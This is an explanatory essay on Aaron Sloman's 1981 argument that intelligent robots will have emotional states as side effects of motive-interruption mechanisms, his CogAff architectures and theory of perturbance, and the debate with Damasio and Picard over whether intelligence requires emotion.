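# Aaron Sloman on why robots will have emotions, and why intelligence does not require them

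## The 1981 argument that robots will have emotions

Aaron Sloman is a philosopher and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who worked at the University of Sussex and later at the University of Birmingham. Much of his work is about the architecture of minds, meaning what parts a mind or control system has, what each part does and how they connect. These parts are usually software rather than physical components.

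In *Why robots will have emotions*, a six-page paper for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) argued that an intelligent robot could have emotions even if its designers never thought about emotion. On their view, any robot that has many motives and limited resources, and lives in a fast-changing world, can get into emotional states.

The 1981 argument is about a robot whose designers gave it only what it needs to act intelligently, with no separate component for emotions. In one sense, a programmer can easily add emotions by giving a robot a variable named "angry", switching it on under certain conditions and tying it to a frown. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, described programs of this sort and called them shallow.

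### Interruption before 1981

Sloman has said that the 1981 paper was much influenced by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also worked in psychology. Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) was a reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs lacked three features of human thought: it is part of a cumulative process of growth and development, it is closely tied to feelings, and it usually serves several motives at once. Simon left growth and development to another paper and addressed the other two.

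Simon started from a processor that does only a few things at a time. He thought the human central nervous system was roughly like this, handling only about seven familiar items in any tenth of a second. Such a processor can pursue a goal by breaking it into smaller routines (walking to a distant block becomes walking one block, crossing an intersection, and repeating). It can also serve many goals by queuing each new one until the current one is finished. Simon pointed out that none of this requires emotion.

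A queue works if goals take up a small share of the available time and arise well before they become critical. Hunger usually meets those conditions, but the need to dodge a flying stone does not, so the processor needs an interrupt system. Simon required that some processing go on almost continuously to notice when conditions call for an interruption, and that this noticing process be able to set the current program aside. He listed three sources of urgent needs: uncertain events in the environment (such as a loud noise), bodily needs, and associations in memory (such as a thought that brings on anxiety).

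Simon then connected interruption with emotion. A sudden, intense stimulus replaces a person's current goals with new ones. It also arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs, and people report feelings at such moments. Simon was mainly interested in the change of goals, which he considered mostly adaptive. For example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and starts an elaborate, sensible response. Interruption becomes harmful when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus then keeps interrupting the response it set off. Learning reduces the need for interruption. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation has to keep breaking off to attend to the road, but no longer needs to after enough practice.

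Simon said he was writing about human behavior, not the capabilities of computers. The philosopher Michael Scriven had already applied similar reasoning to machines in *Primary Philosophy* (1966), in a passage that the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman (1990) quoted in an online discussion with Sloman. Scriven's android has to cope with emergencies, and during one it will be curt with people who take up its time. If they persist, it will move through irritation and annoyance to anger. Scriven thought these gradations were efficient, with each allowing a bit less courtesy than the one before. He did not think the android needed an uncontrollable temper, and for many purposes it might not need anger at all. But he argued for giving it such states because they are useful, whereas the 1981 argument does not assume that they are.

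### The argument in six steps

Sloman and Croucher treated emotions as complex processes that arise from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. When something fulfils or violates a motive, in reality or in imagination, it can disturb the processes that other motives have started. Understanding emotions therefore requires understanding motives first, and then the architecture in which they operate.

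In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) gave a numbered list of the background assumptions and credited them to Simon and to Sloman's earlier work, including the 1981 paper. Most of the premises in the steps below come from that list. The motive-generators come from the 1981 abstract, and the last two steps follow *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004), which restates Sloman and Croucher's argument.

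1. The robot has many motives, and they do not all derive from one top-level goal. A motive specifies something to achieve, keep or prevent, and tends to influence what the agent does.
2. New motives keep turning up. A motive-generator is a mechanism that produces them in response to events or thoughts. A falling battery level might produce the motive to recharge, and a remembered promise the motive to keep it.
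3. The robot's resources are limited. It is short of time, information or processing capacity, so it cannot consider or act on every motive. Some of these limits are internal (it cannot assess and plan for a large set of motives at once) and some are external (it cannot be in two places at once).
4. The world changes quickly, and the robot neither fully knows it nor fully controls it. Some events happen too fast for the robot to reason through what they imply and what it might do about them.
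5. The robot therefore needs mechanisms that keep watch while other work goes on, and that can interrupt or alter that work when they detect an urgent need. They have to be fast, and so, in Sloman's phrase, "relatively stupid".
6. Once a robot has such mechanisms, it can be in a state where one motive disturbs the processes that serve its other motives. Sloman counts states of this kind as emotional.

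Beaudoin and Sloman designed a small simulated world in which these conditions hold. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of charge, get ill, or start hitting one another when a room gets crowded. Simple robot nannies send the nursemaid signals about the problems they detect, and the nursemaid cannot respond to all of them.

Beaudoin and Sloman answer the objection that better hardware would overturn step 3 by arguing that technology can reduce the external limits but cannot remove them. A robot with a hundred times the processing capacity still has one body and still has to act before it has all the facts. Extra capacity should make disturbances rarer, though the argument doesn't specify how rare. The argument needs only a bottleneck somewhere, for instance where the robot turns motives into plans. It doesn't depend on Simon's picture of a mind that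 does one thing at a time, and Beaudoin and Sloman required the robot to monitor, act and evaluate concurrently.

A designer could not avoid step 5 by giving the robot a timetable with a fixed slot for each motive. Simon considered such a scheme and thought it suited needs that recur fairly regularly, like sleep. It doesn't help with an unpredictable event that needs a response before its slot. Checking for trouble many times a second would help, but that is one way of building the noticing process that Simon asked for.

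Another way out would be an interrupt mechanism that interrupted only when it should. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, explained why nobody can build one. The mechanism exists to protect the robot's scarce capacity for careful thought, so it cannot use careful thought to decide which motives deserve attention. It has to rely on rough rules, which make mistakes. (Sloman's later work adds a quick measure of each motive's "insistence", and fast "alarm" mechanisms.) Step 6 does not strictly need the mistakes, since fear of a real stampede is an emotion on Sloman's account even though the interruption is entirely justified. The mistakes explain why some emotional states do the robot no good.

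Step 6 may count too many states as emotions. Simon mentioned EPAM, an early program that simulated how people memorize lists of syllables. EPAM could interrupt its learning to attend to a new syllable, and hardly anyone would call that an emotion. The 1981 argument's emphasis on motives partly answers this objection. EPAM had only one task, and the interruption served it, so it disturbed no other motive. But many machines fall between EPAM and a frightened person, and the argument draws no sharp line between those that have emotions and those that don't. Sloman accepted this, describing what people normally call emotions as "a somewhat fuzzy subset" of a larger class of states that an architecture can produce.

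### Anger as an example

Scriven's android can show how anger would arise. Suppose a maintenance robot is trying to close a valve in a flooding basement while a bystander keeps asking it questions. The robot has several independent motives, including stopping the water, keeping people safe and being polite (step 1). It explains that it is busy, but the bystander asks again. This triggers a motive-generator that responds to obstruction, giving the robot a new motive to make the bystander stop (step 2). It cannot plan the repair and work out how to handle the bystander at the same time (step 3), and the water is rising (step 4). Meanwhile, a fast mechanism has registered the obstruction and interrupts the repair (step 5).

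The episode might end there, with the robot making a curt remark and returning to the valve. But suppose the motive to rebuke the bystander stays active after he leaves. The robot returns to its plan, but the motive interrupts again, and the robot loses its place and has to start over. One motive is now disturbing the work that serves another (step 6), and the robot is in something like the state of a person who is too angry to concentrate. Sloman would still count the state as an emotion if the motive were only disposed to interrupt, at the next lull or when the bystander reappears.

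No part of this robot is designed to produce anger. The motive-generator is meant to deal with obstructions of any kind, and the interrupt mechanism is meant for emergencies. The planner can handle only a few things at once because every planner has some limit.

### What the argument concludes

Sloman wrote in 2004 that the mechanisms intelligence requires in such a robot "would inevitably produce the *possibility* of emotional states". A robot with these mechanisms will be able to become angry or afraid, but it may spend most of its working life in neither state, and when it does enter one, the state may help it, harm it or make no difference. No one has to design these states. Sloman (1990) made this point in the discussion that Harman joined, writing that the mechanisms are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of generating emotional states.

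The title of the 1981 paper makes a stronger claim than this, that robots *will* have emotions. Beaudoin and colleagues also restated the claim in this stronger form, saying that future robots will exhibit human-like emotional mentation as a necessary by-product of mechanisms with other purposes. To get from "can" to "will", we must also assume that the robot will at some point meet circumstances demanding enough to set off the disturbance. This is very plausible for a robot that works among people for years, but less so for one that sorts parcels in a quiet warehouse. The six steps don't establish whether a robot will meet such circumstances.

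In the 1981 argument, emotional states are side effects of interactions among useful mechanisms, none of which has the function of producing them. Sloman later compared this to thrashing in computers. An operating system shares a processor and a limited amount of fast memory among many programs, moving each program's data in when the program needs it and out again to make room for others. This works well under a moderate load. Under a heavy load, the system keeps moving out data that programs are about to need, so it spends its time switching between tasks and moving data and gets very little work done.

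An engineer can't stop thrashing by deleting the part of the operating system responsible, because no part was written to cause it. The parts involved share out memory and processor time, and the computer needs them. The engineer can make thrashing less likely, though, by adding memory or running fewer programs. The same seems to hold for the robot in the basement, which would lose its temper less often if it had more spare capacity or fewer demands on it.

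The comparison with thrashing is misleading in one respect, because thrashing is always a nuisance, whereas the kind of interruption Simon described often saves the organism. Calling a state a side effect describes its origin but leaves open whether it is useful or needed. Sloman held that such states aren't needed, and complained that many readers had taken the 1981 paper to say the opposite.

Sloman kept Simon's interruption mechanism but used the word "emotion" for certain states that the mechanism can produce. In Simon's summary, emotion is the mechanism itself, and so it is a working part of the mind with an obvious use.

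### Motive, affect and emotion

How much the argument proves depends on what the word "emotion" covers. Sloman thought the everyday word was too muddled for scientific use because it runs together motives, moods, attitudes and several other things. He used "affect" for the whole family of desire-like states, which includes desires, preferences, values, moods and attitudes as well as emotions. To show why this family needs subdividing, he compared a general preference for saving effort with the fear of a stampeding herd. Both are affective states, but the preference is more or less permanent and interrupts nothing, while the fear takes over at once and then passes.

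A motive can exist without any emotion. In Sloman's sense, an emotion is a state in which a part of the system that detects abnormal situations is disturbing other processes, or is disposed to disturb them. The robot's motive to close the valve guides its behavior whether or not anything is being disturbed. If "emotion" meant any motive or preference, the robot would have emotions at step 1 and the other five steps of the argument would be unnecessary.

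The clause about dispositions allows long-lasting states to count as emotions. Grief can last for months, and the grieving person may spend much of that time working or sleeping. Sloman counted it as an emotion throughout, because a reminder or a gap in the day's business can bring it back to the center of attention. He treated love of one's family less consistently. In 2001 he described it as an attitude, a collection of mostly dormant dispositions that can trigger emotional episodes, but in 2004 he listed it among long-term emotions. The boundary between an attitude and a long-term emotion is evidently not sharp.

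Other theorists define emotion as bodily changes, or as the sensing of such changes. The 1981 argument gives them no reason to expect emotions in robots, because none of its steps involves bodily changes. In his 1990 post, Sloman agreed that *feeling* an emotion takes additional mechanisms with which the robot monitors itself. He also agreed that the full human range, including nausea and being startled, would take either a similar physiology or a simulation of its feedback. But he thought that a machine with almost no body could, given the right architecture, be excited at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and sorrowfully disappointed when the proof failed.

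## How the CogAff and H-CogAff architectures produce emotions

The 1981 argument depends on new motives interrupting work already under way, so a designer needs to know what determines which motives can interrupt. Sloman proposed an answer in 1987, and Beaudoin and Sloman used it in their design for a robot nursemaid. When a motive-generator produces a new motive, a fast mechanism gives it an insistence value, a rough measure of the motive's importance and urgency. An attention filter compares this value with a threshold. Motives above the threshold reach the part of the robot that thinks about what to do, and the rest get no consideration. The threshold rises when the robot is busy with something urgent and important.

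The robot can assess a motive properly only after the motive has passed the filter. It can then judge how much the motive matters, what it would have to give up to pursue it, and how long the motive can wait. Some motives have a deadline, like catching a train. For others, the penalty for waiting grows steadily, as with an essay that loses five points for each day it is late.

### An example from the robot nursery

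The nannies in the simulated nursery use simple rules to give each signal they send an intensity, which is the basis for its insistence. For instance, a low-battery signal gets stronger as the charge falls, and a signal about a baby near a ditch gets stronger as the distance shrinks. The nursemaid can also send itself signals when it infers a problem that no nanny can detect.

In Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario, the nursemaid deals with an overcrowded area (intensity 3), a baby with a low battery (4) and a missing baby (5). They gave no number for the threshold, so we will assume it is 2 when the nursemaid is idle and 4.5 when it is planning. We will also assume a second low battery has an intensity of 4. All the numbers are illustrative.

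| Time | Event | Insistence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | An area is overcrowded | 3 | 2 | The motive gets through and planning starts |
| 14 | A baby's battery is low | 4 | 4.5 | The motive waits until the first plan is finished |
| 16 | Another baby is missing | 5 | 4.5 | The motive interrupts planning for the low battery |
| Later | A third baby's battery is low | 4 | 4.5 | The motive gets no attention |

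The nursemaid responds to the missing baby by asking every nanny to report what it can see. It arranges to send a nanny out if the baby doesn't turn up soon, then goes back to dealing with the low battery. So far the mechanism has worked well, apart from the neglect of the third baby.

The intensity of a missing-baby signal depends partly on how long the baby has been out of sight. Suppose it climbs to 6 and then to 7. The nursemaid has already decided to wait for news, but the filter has no access to that decision and keeps letting the motive through. After each interruption, the nursemaid has to recover its half-finished plan and check that it still fits the situation. The nursemaid makes some progress between interruptions, so it has only partly lost control of what it thinks about.

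Raising the threshold to 8 would stop the interruptions, but it would also block a report, at insistence 7, that a baby is at the edge of a ditch. No threshold can block the interruptions and let the report through, because both signals have the same insistence and only careful thought could tell them apart.

A single number and a single threshold are simplifications. Beaudoin and colleagues pointed out that a filter could have different rules for different subjects, so that a perceived threat to one's child always gets through. Such rules would prevent some mistakes, but not all.

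### Motives without reward

The nursemaid's motives come from a separate disposition to look after each baby, not from trying to maximize a score. Sloman held that minds in general can work this way, and called the idea architecture-based motivation. Beaudoin and colleagues explain that a mind can acquire motive-generators through innate mechanisms, development or learning, and that these need not involve reward, pleasure or working out means to an end. For example, evolution could install a generator because it helped an animal's ancestors survive, without the animal representing that benefit.

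Some motives may still be based on reward, but we can't assume that all of them must be. Beaudoin and Sloman had a related reason for doubting that a common scale lies behind every motive. A person may be able to rank some goals by how much they serve health and others by how much they serve friendship, but not be able to rank the two kinds against each other. They added that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C would prefer A to C), and that human preferences are not. This second argument is weaker, since a person who applied a single scale carelessly would also be inconsistent.

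The 1981 argument assumes many independent motives, so it would have to change for a robot that only maximized reward. It would not fail, because such a robot would still have subgoals that compete for its time, and unexpected events could still make one of them urgent.

### The CogAff grid

The filter and the planner are only a small part of a mind. To describe the rest, and to compare different kinds of minds, Sloman developed a scheme called CogAff, named after the Cognition and Affect project that began in 1991. The scheme borrows a division into perception, central processing and action from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Sloman crossed these with three layers:

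- Reactive mechanisms respond immediately to what they detect, inside or outside the system.
- Deliberative mechanisms construct possible futures (or pasts) and compare them.
- Meta-management mechanisms monitor, evaluate and partly control the system's own internal processes.

This gives a grid of nine kinds of component. Perception and action have layers because different central mechanisms need different things from them. For example, a deliberative system benefits from seeing a bridge as "rickety" because it can use that description to consider what would happen if it crossed.

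CogAff also includes alarm mechanisms. An alarm takes input from many parts of the system, looks for simple patterns and can rapidly redirect the whole system. It can learn, but like the filter it makes mistakes. While the attention filter only limits what reaches deliberation, an alarm can also make an animal freeze, flee or pounce. (Whether an alarm is itself a useful emotion is disputed.)

An animal or machine need not have all of these components. Sloman suggested that a fairly sophisticated insect might have only a reactive layer and an alarm, and noted that termites build nests with air conditioning and nursery chambers using reactive mechanisms alone. He accepted that such mechanisms could in principle produce any human behavior. But they would need a stored response for every situation, and he thought a brain large enough to hold them all would probably not fit into the physical universe.

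### H-CogAff, a draft of the human mind

H-CogAff is Sloman's proposal for the architecture of a normal adult human. It has all three layers, which run at the same time with none in complete control. It also has motive-generators, an attention filter, alarms, a long-term associative memory and a stock of "personae", which are culturally shaped ways of behaving that different situations switch on and off. For example, a person might bully subordinates and be servile to a superior.

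The evidence for H-CogAff is indirect. Sloman acknowledged that infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behavior, so observing people's behavior could not show which one they have. He proposed to narrow the choice by asking which designs could have evolved, which brains could implement, and which fit the effects of brain damage and what people notice about their own thinking. These constraints favor some designs but don't single one out, and he described H-CogAff as a first draft.

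### What makes a state emotional

Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz set out Sloman's definition of emotion more exactly in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005). Once the part that watches for abnormal situations has detected something, the system is in an emotional state if one of two conditions holds:

- The part is actually interrupting, preventing, disturbing or modulating processes that began, or would have begun, independently of the detection. This is the episodic clause.
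- The part is disposed to do so, but a filter or a priority mechanism is currently holding it back. This is the dispositional clause.

The nursemaid meets the episodic clause when the motive concerning the missing baby interrupts its planning. If it raised its interruption threshold to 8, it would meet the dispositional clause instead, because the motive would still interrupt its planning as soon as the threshold fell.

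The definition is very broad, like step 6 of the 1981 argument. Even a laptop that slows its processor when it overheats seems to satisfy the episodic clause. The definition becomes more informative when combined with the layers, which let us distinguish primary, secondary and tertiary emotions. Sloman took the terms "primary" and "secondary" from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and added "tertiary" himself.

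| Class | Where it starts | What it disturbs | Sloman's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The reactive layer, including alarms | Whatever the system is doing | Being startled, freezing in terror |
| Secondary | The deliberative layer, in thoughts about what might happen | Deliberation, and often bodily processes too | Apprehension, relief |
| Tertiary | Any layer that can produce insistent motives or alarms | Meta-management, so that control of attention is weakened | Infatuation, humiliation |

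The 2005 chapter lists many kinds of fear, from fear of spiders to fear that one's published proof contains a flaw. Jerking a hand away from a spider requires only a reactive layer and an alarm that responds to small, fast, many-legged things. The fear about the proof could not begin that way, because a flaw in a proof has no characteristic look or sound that a simple detector could pick up. The mathematician has to understand what a proof is and consider what would follow if a step were false, which takes a deliberative layer. If the worry then keeps returning while the mathematician is trying to teach a class, it also disturbs meta-management and has become a tertiary emotion.

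Fears of the same thing can belong to different classes. A person can be apprehensive about going into a cellar that might contain spiders, or lie awake unable to stop thinking about them. The word "fear" covers states that need quite different architectures. Sloman thought this explained why theorists disagree so much about emotion, because each had studied only some of the cases. He also called his own three classes somewhat superficial, since they don't distinguish a flash of anger from jealousy that gradually affects someone's whole life.

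Tertiary emotions require meta-management, which the six steps of the 1981 argument do not mention. As Sloman put it, "you cannot lose what you have not got", so only a system with some control over its own attention can lose that control. A robot without meta-management could be interrupted constantly, but it could not try and fail to stop the interruptions. The argument therefore applies to infatuation and humiliation only if intelligent robots will also have meta-management. Sloman thought there was good reason to give it to them, because a system that deliberates needs some way to choose between methods of deliberating and to notice when one isn't working. The nursemaid has a simple form of meta-management, since its design lets it decide which problem to think about next.

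### Grief and perturbance

The most detailed application of these ideas to a human emotion is Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*. They analyzed grief as a case of perturbance, which they defined as a partial or total loss of control of attention. (Sloman later renamed perturbances "tertiary emotions".)

In their account, loving someone builds an attachment structure, a large collection of motives, motive-generators, plans and rules for assigning insistence that all concern that person. After the person dies, the structure still produces highly insistent motives, which nothing can now satisfy, and these overwhelm the mourner's limited capacity for thought. Grief lasts as long as it takes to reorganize the structure. Reorganizing it involves much thinking about the dead person, which helps to keep the perturbance going.

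In Beaudoin and Sloman's nursery scenario, if a baby dies while the nursemaid is trying to save it, the nursemaid should delete that goal and any actions that served it. To do this, it needs an index linking actions to motives. Grieving could take so long because a mourner has no single entry to delete. In *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, Beaudoin likewise attributes the persistence of grief to the slow work of reorganizing structures spread across the mind.

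The 1996 paper appeared with several commentaries. In *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) objected to the paper's notions of perturbance and self-control and to its treatment of grief. They thought that reducing grief's role to cognitive reorganization neglected other functions it might have in emotional life and motivation. They also considered an information-processing perspective insufficient for understanding human emotions. In their *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin agreed that the architecture would have to accommodate the phenomena their critics raised, and accepted the challenge of showing that it could.

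Beaudoin and colleagues brought back the word "perturbance" in 2020 because they thought arguments about the meaning of "emotion" were unproductive. They also widened the concept to cover cases where a motive disturbs thinking without interrupting it, for example by using up some of the capacity that another task needs, or by making a person think more slowly or more carefully. They applied it to worry, obsession, craving and limerence, the early phase of romantic love in which a person can't stop thinking about someone. In their view, limerence builds an attachment structure and grief dismantles one. Both can last for months, which is hard to reconcile with theories that say emotions last a few hours at most.

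Their most extreme example is a tune stuck in someone's head. The tune can be highly insistent even though it is neither important nor urgent and doesn't drive the person to do anything. This helps separate insistence from importance, but it also supports part of Castelfranchi and Miceli's complaint. If grief and a catchy tune are both perturbances, loss of control over attention can't be what makes grief the emotion it is. The rest of the explanation has to come from the attachment structure and what the intrusive thoughts are about. Beaudoin and colleagues would probably accept this, since they warned against equating perturbance with emotion.

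### How much of this exists as a program

In 1991, Beaudoin was still implementing the nursemaid. In 1997, Wright and Sloman reported a working program, MINDER1, also set in a simulated nursery. It implemented part of the architecture, and they described simple states resembling perturbance that arose in it. This supports the claim that such states can emerge without a dedicated component, at least in a small artificial world.

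H-CogAff as a whole is much less developed. Beaudoin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had implemented many models within the framework, but they called H-CogAff "by no means a complete or detailed specification" and listed detailed models of grief and limerence among the work still to do. Wright and colleagues had been similarly cautious about grief. They showed how a mind could come to grieve, but did not claim that their architecture was part of the causal structure of the human mind.

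Some work on perturbance leads to predictions about people. Beaudoin's theory of sleep onset implies that insistent motives delay sleep. He used it to devise a technique in which a person trying to sleep imagines a series of unrelated scenes, partly to keep those motives from dominating attention. In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues left open whether the technique would work in thorough experiments. Even a clear success would be weak evidence for H-CogAff, because many simpler theories also predict that people fall asleep more easily when distracted from their worries.

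In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin reports that the editors of a four-volume reference work on AI and cognitive science, dated 2026, selected the 1996 paper for inclusion. He argues that most theories of emotion still do not explain how insistent concerns capture attention. He does not claim that perturbance has the rigor or maturity of Newton's laws of motion.

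## Are emotions required for intelligence? Sloman against Damasio and Picard

Sloman held that intelligence needs the mechanisms that produce emotional states, but not the states themselves. Antonio Damasio argued nearly the opposite in *Descartes' Error* (1994). His evidence came from patients who lost much of their capacity for emotion after brain damage. They could still reason well but made disastrous decisions.

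### Damasio's patients

The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They scored average or above on intelligence tests. In *Affective Computing*, the computer scientist Rosalind Picard (1997) retold the story of one of them, "Elliot", whose brain tumor had damaged his frontal lobes. When Elliot had to pick a time for an appointment, he would find reasons for one slot after another without choosing any. He didn't seem embarrassed that someone was waiting. He also kept repeating bad decisions. A healthy person who loses money on an investment learns to avoid it, but a patient like Elliot may keep investing until the money is gone. These patients usually lose jobs, friends and family in much the same way.

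Damasio and his colleagues rejected some obvious explanations. The patients knew the relevant social facts and could apply logic to them, and they had no general problem with attention or language. But they did not respond emotionally to complicated situations, for example by feeling embarrassed in company. Damasio concluded that this lack of emotion was an important cause of their bad decisions.

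He called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without being able to explain it, describes how the mechanism would work:

1. An experience, such as losing money, changes the state of the body.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
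3. When a similar situation comes up, the link triggers the same kind of emotion. The brain may recreate the bodily state or bypass the body and simulate it, in what Damasio called the "as-if body loop".
4. The feeling marks an option as good or bad, which steers the person away from bad options without a full analysis.

This would explain why Elliot couldn't choose an appointment. Nobody has time to work out every consequence of every option, and people can't tell by logic alone which ones are worth the time. On Damasio's account, healthy people use feelings to narrow the search, and Elliot lacked those feelings.

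### The Iowa gambling task

No laboratory test had detected the patients' problem until Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss, and the player has to find out from experience which decks are worth choosing. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the payoffs card by card. For each ten cards, they work out as follows:

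| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | Win $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Win $250 |

Healthy players gradually moved from decks A and B to decks C and D. The patients preferred A and B throughout.

*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* reviews three explanations that Bechara and colleagues considered. The patients might be unusually attracted by rewards, insensitive to punishment, or insensitive to anything in the future. To separate these, the researchers made a version of the task in which losses came immediately and rewards came later. The good decks had larger losses, but their rewards more than made up for them. Someone who craved rewards or ignored losses should have liked the good decks. The patients still chose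 the bad ones, which suggests that they were insensitive to the future.

The researchers then looked for a bodily signal. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with healthy players on skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The healthy players' skin conductance began to rise before they took a card from a risky deck, but the patients' did not. Damasio took this to mean that the healthy players' brains were learning to predict bad outcomes.

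During the game, Bechara and Damasio also asked players what they understood about it. According to *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*, healthy players began to express hunches after about 50 cards, and only later clearly knew which decks were good. The Iowa group claimed that the bodily response came before the knowledge. If so, feeling was guiding the players before they could have reasoned out the answer. This is the best experimental evidence for Damasio's view, because it goes beyond showing that patients lose two abilities together.

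### Later experiments

Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned this result in 2004. They thought the Iowa group's open-ended questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes the questionnaire they used instead, which asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and estimate what the deck would pay over ten cards. Maia and McClelland concluded that players can learn enough about the decks early in the game to not need implicit emotion.

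In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) tested players' knowledge by questioning them after every ten cards, and also recorded their skin conductance. Players learned to choose well after they knew which decks were good. If bodily responses had been guiding them, their learning should have followed the appearance of different skin responses to good and bad decks, but it did not.

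Defenders of Damasio have some good replies. *Emotion-based learning* points out that Maia and McClelland measured what players knew but not what they felt, so feelings may still have helped. Damasio also never claimed that markers had to be unconscious or that they replaced reasoning. And *Performance Under Stress* acknowledges that asking players to assess the decks every few minutes may encourage them to reason more than they otherwise would.

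These replies show that somatic markers could still be at work, but accepting them means giving up what made the original finding so impressive, that the body seemed to respond before the player knew anything. The patients may be better evidence for Damasio. According to the 1996 study, some of them realized what their actions would lead to and still failed to act accordingly. If so, knowing which deck is bad isn't always enough to make a person avoid it.

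The patients may also have failed for a reason that has little to do with emotion. In the original game, deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards and doesn't produce its $1,250 loss until the ninth, so a player who has learned to like the deck has to unlearn that preference. Patients with ventromedial damage are often poor at such reversals, and *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that this could explain their results. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* also lists poor results after damage to three other brain areas, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is better known for its role in working memory than in emotion.

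These problems matter because the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one task, as Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observed in a 2006 review. The as-if loop also makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring the body, since a player with no skin response could be using a simulated one. The patients do have trouble in everyday life, but the card game hasn't established that a lack of feeling causes it.

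### Picard's lesson for machines

Picard thought the AI programs of her time were rather like Elliot. They had expert knowledge, usually as a huge set of rules, but couldn't judge which choices mattered. In her first technical report on the subject, she wrote that emotions might improve computers' decisions. In the book, she went further and argued that computers will need "emotions or emotion-like mechanisms" alongside their rules to be truly effective at making decisions.

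She also wanted computers to recognize their users' emotions. Her example is a piano tutor that watches a pupil's face and posture, and perhaps measures heart rate and breathing. If the pupil is interested, the tutor offers harder exercises. If the pupil is frustrated and making mistakes, it slows down and encourages them. Picard did not want the tutor simply to keep the pupil happy, since a good teacher sometimes has to let a pupil struggle.

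In support, she cited experiments by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford. People who had just had a lesson from a computer rated it more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Even computer science students, who knew that computers have no feelings to hurt, did this. Picard inferred that people naturally bring emotional communication to computers, which ignored it at the time. But in *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), she wrote that some machines are useful as rigid tools and should stay that way.

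A tutor that notices frustration would be useful even if emotion contributed nothing to human reasoning, so the case for it doesn't depend on Damasio. Sloman's objections could undermine Picard's claim about decision-making, which relies on Damasio's work.

### Could both abilities depend on a third thing?

Sloman began criticizing Damasio in print with *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (1998). Frontal-lobe damage impairs both emotion and intelligence, and Damasio inferred that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman's main objection is that the damage may have disabled a mechanism that both depend on, in which case neither need depend on the other.

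Sloman illustrated this in 2001 with thrashing in overloaded computers. If a fault leaves a computer able to run only one program at a time, it will no longer thrash, but it will also be much less useful. No one would conclude that computers need to thrash to be useful.

Sloman suggested that the shared mechanism might control attention. People need it both to manage their own thinking and to have tertiary emotions, in which they partly lose control of their attention. His suggestion fits Elliot's case quite well. Someone who spends half an hour choosing an appointment has failed to notice that further thought isn't worthwhile, and noticing this is a function of meta-management.

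The objection shows only that Damasio's conclusion doesn't follow from the brain damage alone; the conclusion could still be true. Damasio also had a proposed mechanism and the skin-conductance results, so his case was stronger than the inference Sloman criticized. But we can extend Sloman's objection to the skin responses. A player's brain might judge that deck B is bad, and this judgment might cause both the sweating and the decision to avoid the deck. The sweating would then predict good choices without contributing to them.

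Researchers would need to remove the feeling while leaving the judgment intact, and see whether people still chose well, to settle the matter. The original experiments could not separate the two, because brain damage may remove both at once.

Even if Damasio is right that human brains use feelings to narrow down options, it does not follow that every intelligent system must do so, any more than the way birds fly shows that aircraft must flap their wings. Sloman thought of intelligence as a varied cluster of capabilities, which different architectures could provide in different ways. Picard's "emotion-like mechanisms" partly allow for this, since a machine might do the same job without having emotions.

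### Trivial or false?

Sloman added a second objection in 2004, about the meaning of "emotion". If the word covers all goals and preferences, then intelligence does require emotion, because an agent needs goals to have a reason to act and preferences to choose between options. Sloman called this a truism that Hume had already noted and that needs no evidence from brain science. If "emotion" instead means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another, he thought it was false that intelligence requires emotion, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions.

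The second half of this dilemma has a gap, because something that is often disruptive could still be necessary. An immune system, for example, is necessary even though it sometimes attacks the body. To show that intelligence doesn't require disruptive states, Sloman needs his other argument, that they are only side effects of useful mechanisms.

Damasio's position also seems to fall between the two meanings. A somatic marker is more specific than a preference because it is a fast, learned reaction to a particular kind of option. Whether people need such reactions to decide well is a factual question. A marker also doesn't normally disrupt deliberation, since its purpose is to help by narrowing the options.

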